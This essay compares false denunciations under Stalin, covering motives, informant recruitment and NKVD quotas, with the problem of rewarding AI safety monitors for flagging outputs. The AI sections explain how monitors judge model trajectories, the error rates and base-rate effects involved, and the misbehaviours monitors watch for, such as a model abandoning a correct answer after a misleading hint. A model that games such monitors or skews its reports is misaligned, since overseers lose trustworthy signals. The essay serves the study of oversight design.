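# Soviet denunciation under Stalin and the problem of rewarding AI monitors for flags

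## Soviet denunciation and AI monitoring: what is being compared

Denunciation, the reporting of other people's wrongdoing to the authorities, was widespread in the Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin, who dominated the country from the late 1920s until his death in 1953. Citizens accused colleagues, neighbours and superiors of hostility to the state in letters, at meetings and in the press. The secret police also recruited informers. Many of the accusations were false, and in the worst years, 1937 and 1938, an accusation could lead to a death sentence.

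Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. They use one AI model, called a monitor, to read what another model writes or does and judge whether it is unsafe. A judgement of "unsafe" is called a flag. One obvious way to train a monitor is to reward it for flags. The Soviet case is a natural comparison because the state wanted reports of enemies and received a great many that were untrue.

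### Denunciations, informants and names extracted in prison

*Denunciation and Social Control* (Bergemann, 2017) defines a denunciation as one person's report to the authorities of another's wrongdoing. That definition would include a police agent's weekly report, so it helps to limit the term to reports people make on their own initiative. An informant is someone the secret police have recruited to report regularly and in secret.

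A denouncer chooses whom to report and when, and may never write again, whereas an informant has an officer who expects the next report. Scherbakova (2001), in *Die Denunziation in der Sowjetunion und im postsowjetischen Rußland*, describes thousands of agents and unofficial collaborators who wrote regularly, and whose material the police summarized for Stalin and the rest of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Denunciations were more varied, which the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, in *A Little Swine* (London Review of Books), links to the shortage of other ways for Soviet citizens to act for themselves or obtain legal redress. For example, a denunciation could be a true complaint about a bullying manager.

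Many names reached the police by a third route: interrogators beat them out of people already under arrest. Scherbakova writes that in 1937 the stock phrase "arrested because of a false denunciation" really meant that somebody had given up the name under interrogation. The phrase suited the leadership because it shifted blame for the terror onto malicious citizens. At the 1939 party congress, speakers dwelt on people who wrote false denunciations, including one man who had supposedly written 112. Prisoners under torture name people to make the pain stop, so we can learn little from these cases about how a reward changes what a free person reports.

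Historians give different impressions of how often citizens denounced others voluntarily. According to Wendy Goldman's *Inventing the Enemy* (2011), the party and the trade unions urged their members to search for hidden enemies among workmates, neighbours and relatives, which produced a flood of denunciations. Scherbakova holds that voluntary denunciations in 1937 were relatively few. As evidence, she reports that Nikolai Yezhov, then head of the secret police, wanted to show Stalin that the whole people was helping, so he ordered regular figures on enemies caught through citizens' initiative. The figures were so small compared with total arrests that he soon stopped asking for them.

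Both accounts may be right. Goldman's book focuses on five Moscow factories, according to an essay on the scholarly website Rorotoko. Denunciations that seemed overwhelming inside a factory could still account for only a small share of more than a million arrests. People also sent accusations to party committees and other local bodies, so Yezhov's figures may leave some out.

### From 1928 to 1953

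In 1928 Stalin's government was starting a crash programme of industrialisation, and the forced collectivisation of farming followed. The secret police, then called the OGPU, led a campaign of confiscation, exile, imprisonment and execution against supposedly rich peasants, or kulaks. The authorities banished 1,802,392 alleged kulaks and their relatives in 1930 and 1931, according to an archival count in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993). After 1933 the police turned to "cleansing" the big cities, the borderlands and the new industrial centres (Shearer, 2001, *Social disorder, mass repression, and the NKVD during the 1930s*).

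In 1934 the secret police became part of the NKVD, the People's Commissariat of Internal Affairs. That December an assassin killed Sergei Kirov, a member of the Politburo, and over the next two years the state repressed former political dissidents. Yezhov took over the NKVD in September 1936. Early in 1937 he complained to the party's Central Committee that state security had wasted its effort on ordinary crime and neglected its secret agents. He said that four fifths of the offences behind its recent arrests were outside the remit of a political police force.

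The Great Terror began that summer with NKVD Order 00447, which gave each region a limit, often called a quota, on the number of people it could shoot or imprison. *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* describes how it ended in November 1938, when the Politburo confirmed a directive halting the work of the special tribunals. Denunciation continued, and Scherbakova puts the number of voluntary denunciations considerably higher in the late 1940s and early 1950s, during the campaign against "cosmopolitanism", than in 1937. The pressure eased after Stalin died in 1953, and the KGB took over the secret police's work the following year.

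The usual totals for arrests, convictions and executions in 1937 and 1938 come from a statistical report that the police compiled in 1953. Getty and colleagues used it to count 1,575,259 arrests by the security police over the two years, 87.1 percent of them on political grounds, and 1,344,923 convictions. The authorities shot 681,692 people in those two years, compared with 1,118 in 1936. Some of those shot had been in custody since before 1937, so the arrest, conviction and execution totals do not cover exactly the same people.

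Other counts are higher. Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017) gives at least 1.7 million arrests and more than 700,000 executions. Ellman argues in *Soviet Repression Statistics* (2002) that the 1953 report leaves out some killings, and that camp records understate deaths because commandants released dying prisoners. After adding deaths in detention and correcting for these gaps, Ellman estimates 950,000 to 1.2 million deaths from repression in the two years. The police figures are more useful for the history of reporting because they count arrests and convictions as well as deaths.

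### The path of a report

The Soviet state had too few police to watch the countryside and needed other people to report to it. Shearer reports that in April 1930 the ordinary police of the Russian republic had 12,887 officers for the whole countryside, and that most rural districts had only one undercover agent, when each village should have had at least two.

Accusations could reach the authorities by several routes. According to Scherbakova, convinced communists usually made theirs openly, and if they wrote a letter, they sent it to a party body rather than the police. Others wrote directly to the NKVD. Goldman also describes accusations going to both the secret police and local authorities. If the police took up a case, they arrested and imprisoned the accused, then investigated and interrogated them. This led to conviction or, more rarely, release.

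Sentences came from ordinary courts, military tribunals or bodies outside the court system, such as the troika. A troika was a panel usually made up of the local party secretary, the local NKVD chief and the prosecutor. A note to the Bukovsky Archive's *31 October 1937* (2016) explains that its sessions were brief and the accused was absent. People sentenced to more than three years generally went to a labour camp.

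The case of the poet Osip Mandelstam can be traced from start to finish. The police arrested him in 1934 for writing a savage epigram on Stalin, and he spent the next three years in exile. Nerler (2017), in *Ossip Mandelstams letzte Jahre*, dates a "writers' conspiracy" against him to the spring of 1938 and places Vladimir Stavsky, secretary of the Writers' Union, at its centre. Stavsky's letter to Yezhov about Mandelstam survives as the *Petition from SSP Secretary V. P. Stavsky to USSR People's Commissar*. By May Mandelstam was in prison in Moscow.

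On 2 August 1938 the NKVD's own Special Board sentenced Mandelstam to five years for "counter-revolutionary activity". He reached a transit camp on 12 October and died there on 27 December, according to the death certificate quoted in *Many Villains and Few Decent People* (2017). Stavsky's letter probably set off the second arrest, though the police had known about Mandelstam since 1934 and might have arrested him anyway.

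At every step someone could have thrown a case out, and for a time they often did. Getty and colleagues give the share of people arrested by the security police who were eventually convicted:

- 20.8 percent in 1920–1929
- 61.7 percent in 1930–1936
- 85.4 percent in 1937–1938

Interrogators beat prisoners, and tribunals convicted people they never saw, so it is more likely that officials at the later stages had stopped checking the work done earlier than that the evidence had improved so much. A mistaken report that an investigator might have dropped in 1925 had a good chance of ending in a conviction in 1937.

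### How an AI monitor works

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic arrangement. The monitor receives the task given to an AI model and either the model's answer or its trajectory, the record of the steps it took. The monitor is instructed to label the work as misbehaviour or benign. In a second version, it must also quote the passage that supports a flag. The misbehaviour may be plain, such as code with a security hole, or subtle, as when a model abandons a correct answer because a hint in the question pointed to a wrong one.

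Some monitors return an estimated probability of wrongdoing instead of a label. The developer then sets the threshold above which the monitor flags. A lower threshold catches more wrongdoing but also produces more false accusations.

Depending on the system around the monitor, software may respond to a flag by blocking the output or stopping the model in the middle of a task, or a person may review the case and decide. Yang and colleagues warn that too many mistaken flags cause needless interventions and can overwhelm human reviewers.

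The simplest way to make a monitor is to give a general-purpose model written instructions, with no further training. A developer can also train a model on labelled examples. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model this way, using 153,581 samples, to sort work into the two classes. Neither method rewards the monitor for flagging.

In reinforcement learning, the monitor judges a case, a formula scores the judgement, and training adjusts the model to make higher-scoring judgements more likely. The score is the model's reward, whereas a Soviet citizen's reward for reporting would have been a benefit such as money or a room. The formula might reward agreement with an answer already known to be right, every flag, or only flags that a reviewer accepts, and monitors trained in these different ways may behave quite differently.

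### Counting the errors

A monitor can go wrong in two directions. A false alarm is a flag against something harmless, and a miss is an unsafe output that goes unflagged. The same words fit a report against an innocent person and a real offence that nobody reports. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
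| Unsafe | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Safe | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor fails to flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags, 495 out of 9,900, or 5 percent. The monitor's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, only 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent, even though both error rates seem low.

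The culprit is the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly unsafe, which is 1 percent in this example. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Yang and colleagues paired each of their 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign one, so the base rate in their test is 50 percent. The same imaginary monitor would have a precision of about 95 percent in that test, only because the mix of what it reads is different.

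Real spies and saboteurs were surely a tiny part of the Soviet population, so even careful and honest citizens asked to look for them everywhere would have accused mostly innocent people. A high share of false reports is therefore not enough to show that the incentives were at fault. One would have to show that reports were less accurate with the incentives than they would have been without them.

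### Does rewarding reports make them less true?

"Less true" can mean that precision falls, so a smaller share of reports is correct, or that reporters start to state things they do not believe. Precision can fall even when reporters believe what they say, for instance when people begin to pass on vague suspicions they would once have kept to themselves.

Under Soviet law, a report could be factually accurate and still send a harmless person to a camp. Mandelstam really had written the epigram, but it did not make him a danger to the state. An AI monitor given a poor definition of "unsafe" could similarly describe a harmless output correctly and still flag it.

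A promised benefit is only one incentive to report. People may also report because they fear punishment for keeping silent, or for private gain at the victim's expense, which requires no payment from the state. A police quota instead puts pressure on the officer who receives the report. Bergemann makes a related distinction between two models of denunciation. In the coercion model, the authorities use threats or, occasionally, rewards, and people report to satisfy the authorities. In the volunteer model, the authorities offer nothing and simply listen, and people report rivals and enemies in order to harm them. Bergemann's evidence comes from the Spanish Inquisition and seventeenth-century Russia, not from Stalin's time, but the distinction is a reason not to assume that unrewarded reports are honest.

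*Denunciations in autocratic regimes* uses a formal model to examine when encouraging denunciation gives the state useful information. It finds that such policies work when the regime is actually quite popular and its opponents are hard to identify by other means. On this view, encouraging denunciation need not produce mostly worthless reports. Much depends on who is reporting and how the state checks the reports.

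The analogy between Soviet citizens and AI monitors is imperfect. A monitor reports every time on what it is given to read, rather than writing on its own initiative, so it is closer to an informant than to a denouncer. The developer who chooses the reward corresponds roughly to the informant's police superiors, and the reviewer who handles the flags corresponds to the investigator. In both settings, somebody acts on a report without having seen everything the reporter saw, so rewarding the report rather than its accuracy could do damage. Only experiments on monitors can settle whether it does so in a machine.

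## What Soviet citizens and informants gained or risked by reporting

The Soviet state rarely paid people for denouncing one another, and Scherbakova says denouncers received no material reward at all. The benefit was usually something the denouncer hoped for but the state had never promised, such as a neighbour's room or a reputation for loyalty. The phrase "rewarded denunciation" is therefore misleading if it suggests a bounty.

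### Payment from the state

The nearest thing to a bounty came in 1928, when officials were seizing grain from peasants accused of hoarding it. The government set aside a quarter of the confiscated grain for poor peasants, who could buy it at low state prices or take it on long-term credit. A poor family could therefore gain by showing officials where a richer neighbour kept his grain. Scherbakova's statement is too broad if she means it to cover this campaign.

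Under the rule, poor peasants benefited only if officials found grain, so inventing a hoard would have brought them nothing. The share also went to the poor as a group, and the informant might get no more than anyone else. The rule probably encouraged reports of real grain, though families may simply have been keeping some of it for the winter.

In the 1930s the press also rewarded informants with fame. One newspaper ran Lena Petrenko's account of how she had caught a spy. Petrenko was a member of the Pioneers, the communist children's organisation. She wrote that she heard a fellow bus passenger whispering in German, followed him to a station buffet and saw him drop a letter containing instructions for sabotage. The police quickly arrested him. Fitzpatrick (1999), in *Everyday Stalinism*, a social history of Russian towns in the 1930s, cites this as an example of how catching spies came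 to seem like great sport to children. The story may be partly or wholly invented, but young readers would have learned from it that reporting a stranger could get their name in the paper.

### Rooms, jobs and quarrels

An obvious gain from denouncing a neighbour was the chance of getting their room. More than ten million peasants moved to the towns during the first Five-Year Plan (1929–1932), and families lived for decades in single rooms, sharing a kitchen with their neighbours. When the NKVD arrested someone, it often evicted the rest of the family a few days later and sealed the door, so everyone in the building could see that a room had come free. In 1939 the satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a joke, which Fitzpatrick retells, about a man who regrets denouncing one neighbour when he learns that another has a bigger room.

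A joke about denouncing a neighbour for his room shows that readers recognised the motive, but not that denouncers got the rooms. Scherbakova says they did not. Between August 1937 and February 1938 the authorities confiscated 7,517 rooms in Moscow, and the NKVD took 4,327 of them, or 58 percent. *Integration of Denunciations As an Accepted Practice in Early Stalinist Humorous Discourse* (Amvrosova, 2022), a master's thesis on *Krokodil*, states instead that an arrest allowed the denouncer to move into the victim's home. Both writers cite the same historian, Natalia Lebina. Some denouncers may have received one of the 3,190 rooms that the NKVD did not take, but a Muscovite who denounced a neighbour for his room was unlikely to get it.

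Arrests also opened up jobs. Around 1930 the state had sent large numbers of young workers, peasants and communists to engineering schools, and Fitzpatrick notes that they rose extraordinarily fast during the terror. Most of them could have benefited without denouncing anybody. But an ambitious deputy could see that a director's arrest left a post to fill, and the leadership was aware of the temptation. In 1938 the party's Central Committee called for members to seek out "careerist" communists who denounced others to advance themselves or to cover up their own mistakes, according to the historian Robert Thurston, whom Amvrosova cites.

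Many denunciations grew out of quarrels in which no job or housing was at stake. The police arrested a young leatherworker after his estranged wife denounced him, and released him only when his aunt appealed. Engineers who favoured competing designs denounced each other, as did members of rival factions in government offices, science and the arts. One former Soviet citizen told an American interviewer after the war that it was dangerous to make even minor enemies, because a neighbour who had argued with your wife might send the NKVD an anonymous letter.

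Fitzpatrick describes a case from a shared flat in Moscow. Igor Lazich, a schoolboy who had twice run away from home, was jealous of a neighbour's son, Konstantin Retinskii, a popular seventeen-year-old at a prestigious military school. Igor had already denounced Konstantin at least once, but the police had not taken it seriously. Then they arrested Igor for putting up "counterrevolutionary posters" and for a letter in which a supposed accomplice claimed to be a spy. Igor had apparently arranged the letter to impress his friends. Under arrest, he named Konstantin as a member of his group, and this time the police acted. Konstantin confessed under interrogation, and a court convicted both boys. Konstantin's mother wrote to the state prosecutor that the accusation was another of Igor's malicious pranks, but the conviction stood because her son had confessed.

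Igor had the same grudge both times, but by the second the police needed suspects for a conspiracy case, which made his accusation useful to them.

### The penalty for silence

Soviet citizens had a legal duty to report certain crimes. Article 58 of the Russian republic's criminal code, adopted in 1926 and amended the following year, covered "counter-revolutionary" offences. *Artikel 58 des Strafgesetzbuches der RSFSR*, a German translation, defines these as any action aimed at overthrowing, undermining or weakening Soviet power, the country's external security or the basic achievements of the revolution. This definition was so broad that it was hard for ordinary people to know when grumbling became a crime.

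Under Article 58-12, anyone who reliably knew that someone was planning or had committed a counter-revolutionary crime, and did not report it, faced at least six months in prison. The law did not require anyone to report mere suspicions. In practice, though, once the police had decided that a man was a spy, his friends and colleagues came under suspicion of having known and kept quiet. The historian François-Xavier Nérard, whose work Amvrosova summarises, counts failure to report among the offences prosecuted most often during the Great Terror.

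The law was harsher on the families of soldiers who fled abroad. Under an amendment of June 1934, adult relatives who had known of the plan and said nothing faced five to ten years in prison. Relatives who had known nothing, and so had nothing to report, could still face five years of exile in Siberia if they lived with the soldier or depended on him.

Officials could also get into trouble for shielding people, whatever the criminal code required. Early in 1937 Ivan Nosov, the party leader in Ivanovo, refused to approve the arrest of some former supporters of Leon Trotsky, Stalin's exiled rival, and was accused of "protectionism". Fitzpatrick knows of several other such cases mainly because the authorities later charged the protectors as enemies of the people and listed their acts of protection as evidence.

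At many workplaces, staff had to attend meetings to find the hidden enemy among them, who had to be someone important. In the spring of 1937 the Politburo told factory managers to hold monthly meetings at which favoured workers could accuse their bosses. Some workers enjoyed this and shouted abuse. Others grew tired of giving up their free time. Because workers had to name someone, they drew up a list of managers to be declared "wreckers" (saboteurs) and put it to a vote so that they could go home as quickly as possible. They may have had no opinion about who was guilty.

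### The penalty for lying

Lying in a denunciation was also a crime. Amvrosova quotes a Soviet encyclopedia of 1931, which gives a maximum of two years in prison for knowingly making a false report to the authorities. Because the offence required knowledge, people were safe from this charge if they passed on a rumour in good faith or if the authorities could not prove their bad faith. Someone unsure about a colleague had to weigh at least six months for silence against at most two years for a deliberate lie. Reporting must often have seemed safer, especially to people who could persuade themselves that their suspicions might be true.

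Informants could be punished for lying only if somebody checked their reports. In one district of the Tatar Republic, the party investigator, Sapiakh Minachev, denounced half the members of the local party organisation, checked the denunciations himself and presented the results to the party bureau. Other communists were afraid to speak against him. His career ended when the police arrested him as an enemy of the people, the kind of charge he had been bringing against others. The regional newspaper remarked that similar things had happened in almost every organisation in the republic.

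According to Fitzpatrick, constantly denouncing others was good self-protection at the height of the terror, but as the purges died down, the authorities often called it slander and treated it as counter-revolutionary. An official in the Leningrad prosecutor's office, who had 175 pages of denunciations in his apartment, had systematically denounced his colleagues and superiors, and the NKVD had arrested several of them. When the NKVD released some of those arrested, he hanged himself in a hotel room.

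These people were eventually punished, but too late to make them careful. In 1937 they could not know that the leadership would soon need culprits for the "excesses" of the terror. Minachev was also checking his own reports, and a penalty discourages false reports only if the writer expects somebody else to check them.

### Accusing others to look loyal

Scherbakova thinks fear was the most important motive for denunciation, and that people feared much more than Article 58-12. Almost everyone had something to hide, such as a merchant grandfather, a relative in a camp or a contact abroad, so people tried to prove their own loyalty by pointing to the disloyalty of their neighbours, colleagues and relatives. The poet Ilya Selvinsky told a meeting of the Writers' Union in 1937 that he had once visited Trotsky and that Nikolai Bukharin, another of Stalin's defeated rivals, could have led him astray.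 He said he was now happy to have exposed the spies by giving evidence to the NKVD.

Poliakovskii, who worked at the "Bolshevik" factory, later described how he and an associate came to party meetings with lists of people they meant to accuse. The two often added names that occurred to them on the spot, and they became so well known that frightened members slipped out of the building when they arrived. Fitzpatrick counts Poliakovskii among the people who became almost professional denouncers, some of whom had decided that extreme vigilance was the way to save themselves.

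High officials did the same on a larger scale. Pavel Postyshev, a party leader who had fallen out of favour in Ukraine, received a new post in the Kuibyshev region on the Volga in 1937. He dissolved 30 district party committees as hopelessly corrupt and had 66 district officials arrested, but this did not save him.

The authorities gave denouncers no guarantee against arrest, and Scherbakova reports from investigation files that many of them were among the prisoners of 1937. A denunciation could even count against its author. One communist had reported his father-in-law as a kulak years earlier, as party duty required. In 1937 the party expelled him because his father-in-law was a "socially alien" connection. Another, who had once reported his mother-in-law for anti-Soviet talk, was later accused of being related to an undesirable.

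People went on believing that denunciation offered some protection. When the NKVD arrested Osip Piatnitskii, an official of the Communist International, his wife Julia was angry with him at first and wrote in her diary that he should have denounced the colleagues she considered suspicious. Denouncing them might have helped him a little, but testing this would require comparing the arrest rates of people who denounced others with those of similar people who kept quiet. People in 1937 had no such figures and could see only that keeping quiet was not safe either.

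### Fear and grudges

Fitzpatrick puts more weight on personal motives than Scherbakova, finding that feuds, bureaucratic rivalries and professional jealousies often produced denunciations, although she also describes people who denounced out of fear. Scherbakova accepts that envy and revenge played a part, but she considers it extremely difficult to say how large, and still ranks fear first.

Some of this difference may come from the evidence. A quarrel is often visible in the letter itself, or in other documents showing that the two people worked in the same office or shared a kitchen. Fear is harder to find in an archive because nobody denouncing a colleague would write that they did it to save themselves. Poliakovskii admitted his methods only after the political mood had turned against people like him. Historians will therefore tend to see more grudges in letters and probably more fear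 in memoirs.

A person could also have both motives, denouncing someone out of fear and choosing whom to denounce because of a grudge. A frightened employee who felt obliged to name an enemy would probably name someone they disliked before a friend. People could act on either motive whether or not the victim was guilty.

Some people denounced others sincerely, with no ulterior motive. Scherbakova describes committed communists who denounced a husband, a wife or even their own children to the party. Many understood their mistake only when they became victims themselves. Different rewards and penalties would have changed little about what they reported, because they believed it.

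### How the police recruited informants

Informants depended on an officer who could do them favours or harm them. Their total number in the 1930s is uncertain, but a wartime figure gives some idea of the scale. *Soviet Informant Numbers, 1942-1951* puts the informants of the OBKhSS, the police branch that dealt with theft of state property, at about 42,000 in early 1942, after conscription, deaths and evacuation had reduced their number. That figure covers a single branch in an exceptional year, and the political police had their own informants.

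Memoirs of the Stalin period suggest that an invitation to become an informant terrified people. Scherbakova writes that most tried to avoid regular contact with the secret police because any closeness seemed to increase the danger of arrest. The NKVD was constantly arresting its own officers. Informants in the labour camps had more to fear from their fellow prisoners, who murdered a number of them in the late 1940s.

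According to *Special Accounting of Former White Guards*, the NKVD in the Sumy region of Ukraine used informants and planted agents to organise and falsify cases against supposed rebel organisations during the terror of 1937 and 1938. Such an informant was helping an officer build a case the officer had already decided on, and would have gained nothing by reporting that the suspects were harmless.

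The fullest picture of recruitment comes from a later, calmer period. *Contracting for Counterintelligence* (Harrison, 2019) examines 21 case histories of informants from the archive of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania. Harrison dates 20 of them to 1961–1964, although the archive reference for one of these is September 1960. The other is from 1975. The KGB compiled the histories as examples of good practice, so they include only successes. Its other files describe many useless informants and incompetent officers.

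In 1961 the Lithuanian KGB had 1,181 officers and staff and 5,435 informants, about two informants for every thousand of Lithuania's 2.7 million people. Just over half the informants were "agents", who had written out and signed a promise to cooperate and chosen a codename. The rest were "trusted persons", whom the KGB considered politically reliable and who signed nothing. All 21 case histories are about agents.

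By the KGB's own account, 19 of the 21 informants agreed to work for it without an explicit threat, and the other two agreed after being threatened. But two thirds of the 21 had something in their past that could be used against them. Some came from families prominent before the war, and others had collaborated with the German occupiers or fought against Soviet rule. Harrison points out that people with such records could work out for themselves that refusing might lead the KGB to look into their past, and so agree without being threatened.

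The cases of two fathers show how little "consent" to inform might mean. Their families had returned to Lithuania from South America in the 1950s, and their sons hated it and risked prison by campaigning to leave. The KGB asked one father to report on his son and coached him on how to argue for the Soviet system. It reached the other through an informant who befriended the family. Nobody appears to have threatened the fathers, but only the KGB was offering to keep their sons out of a labour camp. Both men cooperated, and their sons eventually became agents too and informed on their friends.

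One of the two agents recruited under an open threat was a Catholic priest codenamed "Beržas". The KGB had evidence that he had tolerated anti-Soviet talk in his congregation and helped divert timber from a collective farm for a private house. At first he gave some information about other priests, but then he began to delay his tasks and refused to report in writing. His officer responded by lecturing him regularly on religion and science. When the priest's work improved, the officer gave him an expensive birthday present. Harrison suggests that the present may have made him feel appreciated, or perhaps more compromised.

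Like the priest, new agents in about 40 percent of the histories avoided their duties, for example by missing meetings or handing in reports late. Harrison finds that agents who had consented were as likely to do this as those under pressure, but the sample includes only two openly coerced agents, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### What informants received

Pay for the NKVD's agents in the 1930s is hard to establish. In the 1960s agents were in principle unpaid. Their written agreement did not mention compensation, and officers were supposed to give only small rewards, for exceptional work. Six of the 21 agents received something, usually money or a gift of scarce goods or services. One got holidays at a spa. An officer found a job for the wife of another agent, "Algis", a factory worker who had served a ten-year sentence for fighting in the German army.

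For many agents the greater benefit was probably official favour. "Neman", a journalist, had made propaganda for the Germans as a young forced labourer and believed this was blocking his career. When the KGB approached him in 1959, he saw a way to clear his name and became a prolific informant. The KGB's records of successful agents show little sign that they were paid by results. Officers gave presents to show they valued an agent and to strengthen a personal tie, generally after the agent's work had improved.

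KGB officers also checked what informants told them. Eight of the histories mention monitoring by another informant, an undercover officer or eavesdropping, and Harrison thinks checks may have been so routine that the others left them out. Other trusted sources confirmed what "Algis" reported. An informant who made things up in 1961 ran a real risk that his officer would find out, whereas Minachev in the 1930s had been able to vouch for his own accusations. The people being watched were also in less danger. Harrison writes that the police under Stalin dealt with suspects by killing them, while by the 1960s the KGB was content to watch them.

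Even under this more careful system, some officers in the KGB's Lithuanian branch paid informants bonuses for routine work or for no work at all. A KGB officer found this in June 1962 while reviewing how the branch was spending its special funds.

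## How police quotas and Stalin's expectations shaped the cases

The police officers who received reports were under pressure too. NKVD Order 00447, which Yezhov signed on 30 July 1937, set out how many people he expected them to find. These numbers were limits that a region needed permission to exceed, but so many regions asked for higher ones that the operation ended with five times as many death sentences as Yezhov had planned.

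### How Order 00447 worked

Stalin began early in July by instructing regional party and police chiefs to register all the kulaks and criminals who had come home from exile or prison. They had five days to report how many they wanted to shoot and how many to send away, and to nominate a troika to pass sentence.

*The Great Terror*, a chapter of *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (Jansen and Petrov, Hoover Institution, 2002), gives some of the numbers that regional leaders proposed. Sergei Mironov, the NKVD chief in Western Siberia, had registered 10,924 people to shoot and 15,036 to imprison. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, proposed shooting 8,500 and imprisoning 32,805. Yezhov and his deputy Mikhail Frinovsky adjusted the figures. The final order initially allowed both regions fewer victims than they had proposed, with 5,000 executions and 12,000 terms of imprisonment for Western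 Siberia and 5,000 and 30,000 for the Moscow region.

Yezhov (1937), in *Mass Repressions*, a translated excerpt from the order, claimed that former kulaks, escaped prisoners, church activists and members of banned parties were hiding in the countryside and getting into factories and railways. He divided them into two categories. Officers were to arrest and shoot the "most hostile", while the "less active though also hostile" would get eight to ten years in a camp or prison. For many of these groups the order also mentioned continuing anti-Soviet activity, but Gregory, in another Hoover Institution chapter, *The Great Terror*, argues that in practice belonging to one of the groups was enough. People who had already served a sentence could still be targeted.

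The officers responsible for each part of a region formed an "operational group", which drew up a list of people to arrest and sent it to the regional NKVD chief for approval. After the arrests, the group interrogated its prisoners, wrote a short indictment and recommended a sentence. A confession could replace any other evidence. The troika then confirmed the sentence or moved the prisoner from one category to the other, and the same operational group carried out the executions.

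The police faced few obstacles. Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief prosecutor of the Soviet Union, told regional prosecutors that they need not insist on legal procedure or approve arrests in advance. On 9 October 1937 the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death. By 1938, according to Gregory, a case file might contain only a name, an address, an occupation, a one-line charge and the sentence.

### Why the regions asked for more

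Yezhov forbade regional chiefs to raise the figures on their own, but invited them to send him petitions justifying an increase. Gregory thinks the chiefs concluded that not asking would make them look slack, or even like enemies.

They had some reason to think so. Yezhov called the regional chiefs to Moscow on 16 July, and Mironov later testified that Yezhov threatened those who showed "operational inertness" and had several of them arrested within days. Jansen and Petrov find that the dates do not quite fit. The Omsk chief lost his post on 23 July but was arrested no earlier than 10 August, and two others whom Yezhov had supposedly criticised were promoted that autumn. The police did arrest several other regional chiefs that month. Another participant, Aleksandr Uspensky of Orenburg, remembered his colleagues trying to outdo one another with gigantic figures.

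Both men were under arrest when they gave these accounts in 1939. A prisoner accused of excesses would naturally say that fear drove him to them, so Uspensky's less flattering version deserves some weight. The chiefs could have been both afraid and competitive.

Success also brought honours. On 17 July the state awarded Yezhov the Order of Lenin. He received it ten days later at a ceremony where some 120 other NKVD executives also received decorations, according to Jansen and Petrov's chapter *Apogee*. The awards were for earlier work, but the recipients were about to start a much larger operation and could see what the leadership valued. One officer recalled that the mood in Western Siberia "reached ecstasy" when officers there learned that their province ranked second in the country for liquidating enemies.

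In one request for a higher limit, Yuly Kaganovich, party secretary of the Gorky region on the Volga, cabled Stalin and Yezhov on 4 February 1938 that the troika had finished its work and sentenced 9,600 people within the region's limit. According to the translation in the Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region*, he said officers had discovered more subversive kulaks and former soldiers of the White armies, which had fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war. He asked for 3,000 more executions, 2,000 more second-category arrests and an extension until 20 March.

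Kaganovich justified the request by saying that the region had up to 9,000 "kulak anti-Soviet elements" on its register, but he did not describe any crimes. His figures were round because he was asking for permission to find 5,000 people, most of whom the police had presumably not yet investigated.

Elsewhere the increases were even larger. Omsk province started with a limit of 1,000 executions. On 10 December 1937 its NKVD chief reported 11,050 death sentences and asked Yezhov to approve the last 50, which exceeded the limit, by then 11,000.

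Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2006), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, reproduce the totals for the whole operation, which the historians Marc Junge and Rolf Binner had compiled:

| | Death | Camp or prison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases approved by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
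| All approved limits | 356,105 | 397,210 | 753,315 |
| Sentences passed | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

The Politburo approved 38 percent of the quota increases and the NKVD alone approved 62 percent, but for executions the Politburo's share was 54 percent. The operation also became more lethal as it grew. Yezhov had planned to shoot 28 percent of the victims, but the troikas sentenced half to death.

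Historians disagree about the increases for which only the NKVD's approval is on record. Gregory and colleagues say it is unclear whether they came from the top of the commissariat or from regional offices. Jansen and Petrov believe that Stalin probably authorised them, in notes on incoming requests or in conversation with Yezhov. They cite his written permission to raise the Omsk execution limit from 1,000 to 8,000, and another, from him and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government, for 6,600 more in Krasnoyarsk. But interrogators later accused Yezhov of raising arrest quotas on his own authority during a visit to Ukraine. That accusation, made against a prisoner in 1939, is poor evidence. Stalin's surviving notes are better evidence, but they cover only a small part of the 300,615.

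Whoever approved the increases, the troikas also passed 30,693 more death sentences than anyone had authorised. Gregory and colleagues suggest that regional offices had been acting before their paperwork was complete when the operation suddenly stopped.

### Why limits held better in 1930

Stalin's decree of 30 January 1930 against the kulaks also set limits of 60,000 people for camps or execution and another 150,000 to be deported with their families. Unlike in 1937, when some regions, including the Urals, tried to exceed the limits, the Central Committee refused and demanded "the exact execution" of the decree.

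Regional officials were just as eager in 1930. *The Role of the OGPU in Dekulakization, Mass Deportations, and Special Resettlement* (Viola, 2000) shows that several regions had begun to expropriate or exile kulaks in 1929, before Stalin announced that he meant to eliminate them as a class. The party committee of the Central Black Earth region, south of Moscow, had decided on exile by late June 1929. Viola sees the Politburo commission of January 1930, which Molotov chaired, as an attempt to control a campaign already under way.

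Cost may explain some of the difference. By May 1930 the OGPU had deported 99,515 families against a short-term target of 154,000, a shortfall that Gregory and colleagues attribute to the expense of transport and resettlement. An unexpected trainload of kulaks burdened the state in a way that an extra execution in 1937 did not. The refusal to raise the target was hardly merciful, since the deportations continued through 1931, but it shows that a numerical target need not keep growing.

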